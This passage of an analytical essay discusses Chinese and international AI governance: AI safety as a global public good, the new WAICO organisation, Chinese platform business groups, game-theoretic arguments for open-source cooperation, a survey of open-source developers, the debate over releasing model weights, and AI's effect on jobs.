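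The country that pays could instead keep its research secret and charge for access, turning it into a club good. This would help cover the cost, but countries that couldn't afford it would keep using untested models, and the resulting accidents might affect other countries. Blomquist and colleagues therefore separate the public good, a world with safe AI systems, from the tools for achieving it. Tools such as computing power, money and skilled researchers are rivalrous and excludable. This distinction answers the objection that companies can patent or hide safety techniques, because even if they do, nobody can sell protection from a worldwide accident to one country at a time.

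### What countries would share

Blomquist and colleagues write that the 2024 Shanghai report treats the knowledge and capability needed for governance as the shared good, and covers reliability and fairness as well as safety. They compare this with the frameworks countries already share for aviation and nuclear safety. In September 2024, by contrast, scientists from China and the West meeting in Venice focused on technical safety measures and ways to verify them, and the signatories of the Manhattan Declaration focused on scientific understanding of AI.

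The Shanghai choice fits Jia's view of safety assessment as a way of learning. If Kenya's regulators copied China's list of test questions, China would still have the list and might learn from Kenya's results. But somebody has to run the tests and judge the answers, and an engineer doing this in Beijing can't do it in Nairobi at the same time. Blomquist and colleagues likewise note that expertise and institutional capacity may be rivalrous even when best practices are free to copy.

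The broad meaning of *anquan* also makes it harder for countries to share tests. Most governments would welcome a good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but most have no use for a test of whether it criticises the Chinese government, and some would trust a model less for passing it. Countries could share assessment methods without sharing every standard, but they would have to say which parts they meant to share.

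Blomquist and colleagues also identify three difficulties with treating safety as a public good, one of which is accountability. A few states and companies build the most advanced systems, and calling safety everyone's responsibility could make those states and companies less accountable. The paper suggests building up from local and national rules, as happened with nuclear safety. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led first to improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. This approach keeps responsibility clear, but it relies on learning from accidents, and the paper warns that it may no longer be possible to correct an advanced system after its release.

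Safety work can also make AI more capable, which gives a government reason not to share its methods with a rival. For example, researchers who better understand a model's inner workings may be able to supervise it better, but also to build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues think that some work can be separated from capabilities, including plans for responding to incidents, tools that detect harmful content and shutdown mechanisms. They find research on alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) much harder to separate. They put evaluation in both groups, because simple tests reveal little about how to build a model, while advanced ones may need sophisticated AI to run. They suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on safety methods without the sensitive details. That seems workable for incident reports but much less so for alignment research, because the details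 are most of what another laboratory would need.

The remaining difficulty is fairness to poorer countries, which may see safety requirements as a barrier to development. Similar fears in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones. Helping poorer countries can be the cheapest way to make everyone safer. Suppose four countries each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a dangerous system, and a fifth, which has no testing staff, has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release is about 23% a year. Halving the risk in each of the first four countries reduces this to about 22%, while halving only the fifth country's risk reduces it to about 14%.

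Blomquist and colleagues call this the "weakest link" approach. It depends on the poorer country being the weak link, and they acknowledge that most of the risk may come from a handful of countries. If so, training regulators elsewhere is still fair, but it does less to prevent the worst accidents than stricter control of the leading developers.

### The institutions of late 2026

The United Nations has made the most progress on shared knowledge. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a new scientific panel of 40 experts that independently assesses AI. Governments discussed the panel's preliminary findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's assessments are close to a pure public good, since every government can read them without using them up.

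China has meanwhile built its own organisation. Its 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) called for common standards based on broad consensus and for anyone supplying AI abroad to respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more soon joined, that most members are from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that the organisation's leadership was still unsettled. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's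 *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), which reports on a Foreign Ministry briefing.

The ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South. That addresses fairness and could supply the staff needed for shared test questions, but it offers much less on accountability. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States and draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. If she is right, the two leading AI powers are unlikely to use it to inspect each other's most advanced systems.

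Chinese officials also use "public good" in a different sense from Jia and his co-authors. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang said that AI itself should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But a company can charge for an AI service or block a country from using it, and the computing power that runs it is rivalrous. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception. Wider access to AI may help development, but it doesn't make the systems safer, and without testing it may spread the risks.

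Safety appears to be becoming more important in Beijing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the same forum that Xi Jinping's speech at the July 2026 conference contained his first known reference to a loss of control over AI specifically. She says he may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. Yao finds that Western countries, by contrast, have played down safety in their international agendas, and cites the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes.

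China and the United States are the obvious candidates for Olson's privileged group, since an accident could cost either of them far more than the research to prevent it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, thinks safety may be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests are beginning to overlap. In July 2026 their dialogue on AI was still taking shape, and Lu said China's requirements for the underlying models remained modest.

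## Platforms, open-source AI and who gains from them

Companies build most AI systems and decide who can use them. Before he turned to open-source AI, Jia studied such companies, often with Martin Kenney of the University of California, Davis. They asked whether digital platforms, which connect groups such as buyers and sellers and let other firms do business through them, grow the same way everywhere.

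### The platform business group

Jia and Kenney (2022, first published online in 2021) argue in *The Chinese platform business group* that Chinese and American platform companies have grown in different ways. According to an earlier draft, *Different Evolutionary Paths*, the big companies of the American West Coast develop new services, buy other firms and invest in start-ups. Tencent, Alibaba and the travel agency Trip.com do the same, but they also take stakes in established firms that stay independent, and they list parts of their own business on the stock market without giving up control. This creates a group of companies with the platform at the centre, sending customers and data to the firms around it.

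In 2008, Trip.com bought 15.39% of Home Inns, a hotel chain it favours on its website. Alibaba needed parcel deliveries across a country with no efficient national carrier, so in 2013 it formed Cainiao, a joint venture that included six logistics firms. Its partners provided much of the money. Amazon, by contrast, had patient shareholders and could afford to build its own network.

Jia and Kenney trace the difference to Chinese conditions. Few shoppers had credit cards, and buyers and sellers didn't trust each other, so Alibaba held the buyer's money until the buyer was satisfied with the goods. This service grew into Alipay. By 2019 Alipay and Tencent's WeChat Pay handled 94% of online payments in China. Regulators seldom enforced antitrust law and let platforms favour their affiliates. Google's open-source Android also helped, because Chinese companies could build on it without depending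 on an operating system that someone else controlled.

This is good evidence that models other than Silicon Valley's work, but weaker evidence that anyone chose the alternative, since the companies were mostly adapting to the conditions they found. Some of those conditions came from outside China. In *Western finance and the rise of Chinese tech power*, Lianrui Jia of the University of Sheffield stresses that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance grew with the help of foreign stock markets and large Western investors.

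Policy could still change how the model developed. Jia and Kenney doubted that it would spread abroad, partly because foreign regulators might not accept it, and they repeated the point in *The Emerging Regulatory Regime* (2021), a study of Tencent in Europe. The model soon ran into trouble in China too. The planned listing of Ant Group, Alipay's parent, collapsed in November 2020, and in December 2021, during the campaign against technology companies, Tencent gave most of its stake in the retailer JD.com to its own shareholders.

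### Choosing a different route

Jia's Chinese essays present the path more openly as a choice. His staff page lists two from 2021, one on whether algorithms in the gig economy can be neutral and one on the "multiple technical routes" of the digital future, and two from 2023 on "digital post-Fordism". Fordism is assembly-line mass production in which each worker does a small fixed task, and post-Fordism usually means more flexible production that relies on workers' skill. One of the 2023 essays has a subtitle about "choosing again" how to organise digital production, with the aim of common prosperity.

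Jia's 2022 paper on platforms makes an economic argument for choosing again. He follows the legal scholar Tamara Lothian in defining the most advanced way of producing as the one that keeps surpassing itself and releases the most human creativity, even if another is more efficient. That was the assembly line in the industrial age, and he thinks that in the digital age it is "peer production", in which scattered volunteers make something together, as they do with Wikipedia and open-source software. But volunteers found it hard to supply a stable commercial product. Platforms solved this by organising the volunteers, and so gained control over the work and much of the income.

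Jia identifies three ways platforms affect who gets what. They set commissions, often 15% to 30% or more. They hoard data, which attracts advertisers and investors and keeps smaller rivals behind. And they control something that other industries need, such as an app store or a payment system. But the ride-hailing company Didi has competitors, including ordinary taxis, so its commission may be no more than the market price, and Jia doesn't conclude that platforms simply live off other people's work. He also says systematic evidence is lacking on whether Chinese platforms have widened social divisions.

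Jia's remedy for data hoarding is to store people's data separately from the applications that use them. This is the clearest example of what choosing a technical route could mean. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, regrets that its design did not separate the two, which left each company holding its own users' data. His Solid project keeps each person's data in a separate store, and companies must ask permission to use the data. A courier with five years of good ratings could then take them to a rival platform instead of starting again. Jia wants governments to support alternatives like this through public purchasing, and to fine platforms that secretly keep copies.

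Solid would make it easier for the courier to leave, but only if another platform has enough customers to be worth joining. It would also need a rule for who controls a customer's rating of a courier. For couriers who stay, Jia proposes collective bargaining over commissions and piece rates, under procedures that the state guarantees without setting the price itself. He cites talks that JD.com and the delivery company Meituan held in China, and Australia's 2021 law requiring platforms to negotiate with news publishers.

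Couriers need independent representatives if they are to bargain on equal terms. Yu Fei (2026) writes in *Running for Survival* that China lacks a mechanism for dialogue with workers. A magazine's short film about Beijing couriers came out that April and was then removed from the Chinese internet by order. Apart from one exceptionally high earner, the couriers in the film made about 3,000 to 8,000 yuan a month. On 12 June the International Labour Organization adopted the first global convention on decent work in the platform economy, and China voted for it. The vote supports Jia's direction, but the film's removal suggests that his procedure is far from working.

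### The case for cooperation

In July 2025 Jia applied a similar argument to AI in *Open-Source AI*, a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He is the first of its eight named drafters, who include Zhao Jing, and Xue Lan was an adviser. The report defines open-source AI broadly, as publishing the software, tools, models or data behind a system so that others can use or develop them.

The drafters accept that competition has value but give three reasons why it cannot drive AI forward alone. First, "scaling", or improving models with ever more data and computing power, is only one way to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite limited resources, so outspending rivals doesn't guarantee a lead. Second, progress may be held up by a lack of things other than resources, such as formal mathematical libraries for training models to reason,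 better model designs, or hardware and software that fit together. Companies then have no single thing to compete for. Third, AI becomes useful to society only when people in many industries adapt it to their work, which a laboratory cannot do by itself.

These are good reasons to doubt that the richest company must win, but they are less convincing as reasons to cooperate, because companies can also compete over ideas and designs, and DeepSeek was a competitor. The third reason is the strongest, because a hospital or a building firm knows things about its work that no model developer does.

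Cooperation, as the drafters define it, also has three parts. "Relatedness" means the parties recognise that they depend on each other and decide accordingly. "Consensus" means they look for shared beliefs or interests. "Recursiveness" is how each party chooses once it has recognised relatedness and consensus, and the drafters describe it as a move from a "Nash equilibrium" to a "Kantian equilibrium".

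In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In a Kantian equilibrium, an idea developed by the economist John Roemer, each party picks the action it would want everyone to take. The paper explains this with the Confucian rule that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves.

Suppose firms A and B each make an improvement worth $5 million a year to its owner. Publishing it gives the other firm $4 million a year and costs the owner $3 million in lost customers. The table shows each firm's annual gain in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

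| | B publishes | B keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A keeps it secret** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B publishes, A gets 9 by keeping its work secret and 6 by publishing. If B keeps its work secret, A gets 5 by doing the same and 2 by publishing. Secrecy is better for A either way, and for B as well, so both end up with 5. A Kantian firm compares only the cases in which both do the same thing, so it publishes, because 6 is more than 5.

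This reasoning doesn't stop the other firm from taking without sharing. A Kantian firm that meets an ordinary one gets 2 while its rival gets 9, and its shareholders may not accept that for long. The drafters call for a culture and institutions that favour cooperation but specify no penalty for firms that only take.

Repetition encourages sharing a little. If A cheats and B then keeps everything secret for good, A gets $9 million in the first year and $5 million in each later year, instead of $6 million every year. Both totals reach $24 million after four years, so A loses money by cheating only from the fifth year, and four years is a long time in AI. B also cannot exclude only A from work it publishes for everyone, so to punish A, B must also close its work to the firms that did share.

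A licence could require anyone who builds on a model to publish their changes, as some open-source software licences do. Qwen and DeepSeek have released many of their best-known models under permissive licences without this condition. These licences attract more users, including those who contribute nothing in return.

Firms may also publish for selfish reasons. Suppose each firm sells cloud computing, and publishing a model brings in another $4 million a year from customers who need computers to run it. Firm A then earns $10 million instead of $9 million by publishing if B publishes, and $6 million instead of $5 million if B doesn't. Both firms publish, which is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. This seems a more likely explanation for much of today's open-source AI than a change in how companies reason, but the incentive lasts only as long as the extra sales do. Angela Zhang and Alex Yang,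 in Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, say that Chinese industries repeatedly attract too many companies, which compete fiercely and then consolidate. If this happened in AI, the surviving companies would have less reason to give their models away.

Open-source AI also depends more on big companies than open-source software did. The drafters note that a model is too complex and opaque for volunteers to write together, and that the cost of building one makes the companies that release models the main bottleneck. They therefore make cooperation the central aim, whereas the software movement began with the user's freedom to run, study, change and pass on a program. But in much of what they call cooperation, a few companies publish models and many other people use them. This is more like the platforms in Jia's 2022 paper than the peer production those platforms replaced.

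### What the developers answered

For the same report, the drafters surveyed Chinese participants in open-source AI between 14 and 19 July 2025. They recruited through ModelScope, an online community where developers share models, and received 1,136 valid responses. About 70% said they had joined because they believed AI should be open, and 43% because the community made models easier to use.

Respondents were less sure about safety than about the other possible benefits of openness. Only 61% saw at least some benefit for safety, compared with more than 70% for each of the other five benefits listed in the questionnaire. Better control of safety risks was a reason to choose a closed model for 43% and an open one for 32%. Cost was more often a reason to choose open models (56%) than closed ones (29%). Unknown safety risks were the most common obstacle to using open-source AI, at 37%, compared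 with 23% for problems with legal compliance. People seem to worry more about undiscovered risks than about breaking a known rule, which fits Jia's argument for assessments that look for unfamiliar risks.

The survey sample was not random, because people chose whether to answer and the invitation reached only those already using ModelScope or its developer groups. The margin of error for a random sample of this size, about three percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. The 70% mostly shows that people who join an open-source community like open source, and it can't be extended to Chinese programmers in general or to companies that rejected open models.

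The drafters also had a reason to choose flattering questions and read the results hopefully, though this does not mean that anyone altered the answers. Two of the eight work for AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute. The report praises Alibaba's Qwen models and its ModelScope platform, which is one of the report's supporting organisations. The drafters say that nearly 80% of respondents were optimistic about the returns on their investment in open source, but only 49% had already gained anything. Another 31% had gained almost nothing so far but expected to soon, and the remaining 20% expected nothing for a long time.

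The same bias makes the doubts about safety more credible. If even enthusiasts on an open-source site prefer closed models for controlling risk, other users probably have at least as many doubts. The respondents could still be wrong, since the survey measured their opinions about safety and not actual accidents.

### Releasing the weights

Those doubts are relevant to a wider dispute about "weights", the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and change the model.

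With open-source AI, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, outside researchers can look for faults without asking the developer, and no company can cut off a user or raise the price. Jia made the economic case for open source in a June 2026 lecture in Shenzhen. Shenzhen Daily reports that he cited an estimated $7 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure and the chip company Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion as signs of a highly concentrated industry. He suggested that open-source communities might prove more sustainable and innovative in the long run than closed models and ever more computing power.

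The main objection to open models is that nobody can take published weights back. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block certain requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer will never see what they ask it. Chinese safety assessment doesn't solve this problem, because the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public and not to someone running a model privately.

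Supporters reply that critics should count only the danger a release adds. If people can already do the same harm with a search engine or an older model, withholding the new one achieves little. Closed models aren't fully secure either, since users find ways around their refusals and thieves could steal the weights.

The harm an open release adds depends partly on whether defenders have had time to prepare. If a closed model that can find flaws in hospital software appears in January and an open model catches up in July, hospitals have six months to find and fix the flaws with the closed model's help. Delay is less useful against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can repair people's bodies the way they repair software. For most models the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks, but a developer should test for the few abilities that could cause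 irreversible harm before publishing the weights, because it can't undo the release. The 2025 drafters call for attention to the safety problems of releasing frontier models, but they don't propose a level of capability at which a company should withhold one.

### Jobs, factories and the price of a free model

Most of Jia's Shenzhen lecture was about work. According to Shenzhen Daily, he said that more than 70% of programmers are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI, though what they do and need to know will change. That could still leave many who do lose their jobs. His examples were people who gained new abilities. One man caring for a chronically ill relative built a health assistant in two days and can now do a similar job in two hours. The construction engineer who taught an AI system his trade also gained, but one person now does work that used to take seven, and an economy that changes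 in this way needs other jobs for the people replaced.

Jia expects the wider gains to come slowly, and compares AI with the electric motor. Early electric factories often put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor around the work. Jia puts the delay at nearly 40 years. AI may spread faster, since a company can install software without rebuilding its factory, but the company still has to change who does what and who checks the results. Jia uses the Hollywood writers' strike to show that people can bargain over such changes. In his account, the dispute was more about who owns what AI produces and whether writers have a right to know when a studio uses it than about banning AI.

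Some Chinese writers expect open models to change ownership. Xi Heng and Wang Han (2025), in *以开源通用模型奠定数字社会主义的技术基石* (Open general-purpose models as the technical foundation of digital socialism), see them as a "technological commons" that challenges the big companies' monopoly on computing power. But publishing a model does not change who owns the machines that run it. Suppose a clinic pays $100 a month for an AI service, $30 for the model and $70 for computing. A free model saves the clinic $30, but the other $70 still goes to the data centre's owner. If the lower price brings in more clinics, the owner earns more than before.
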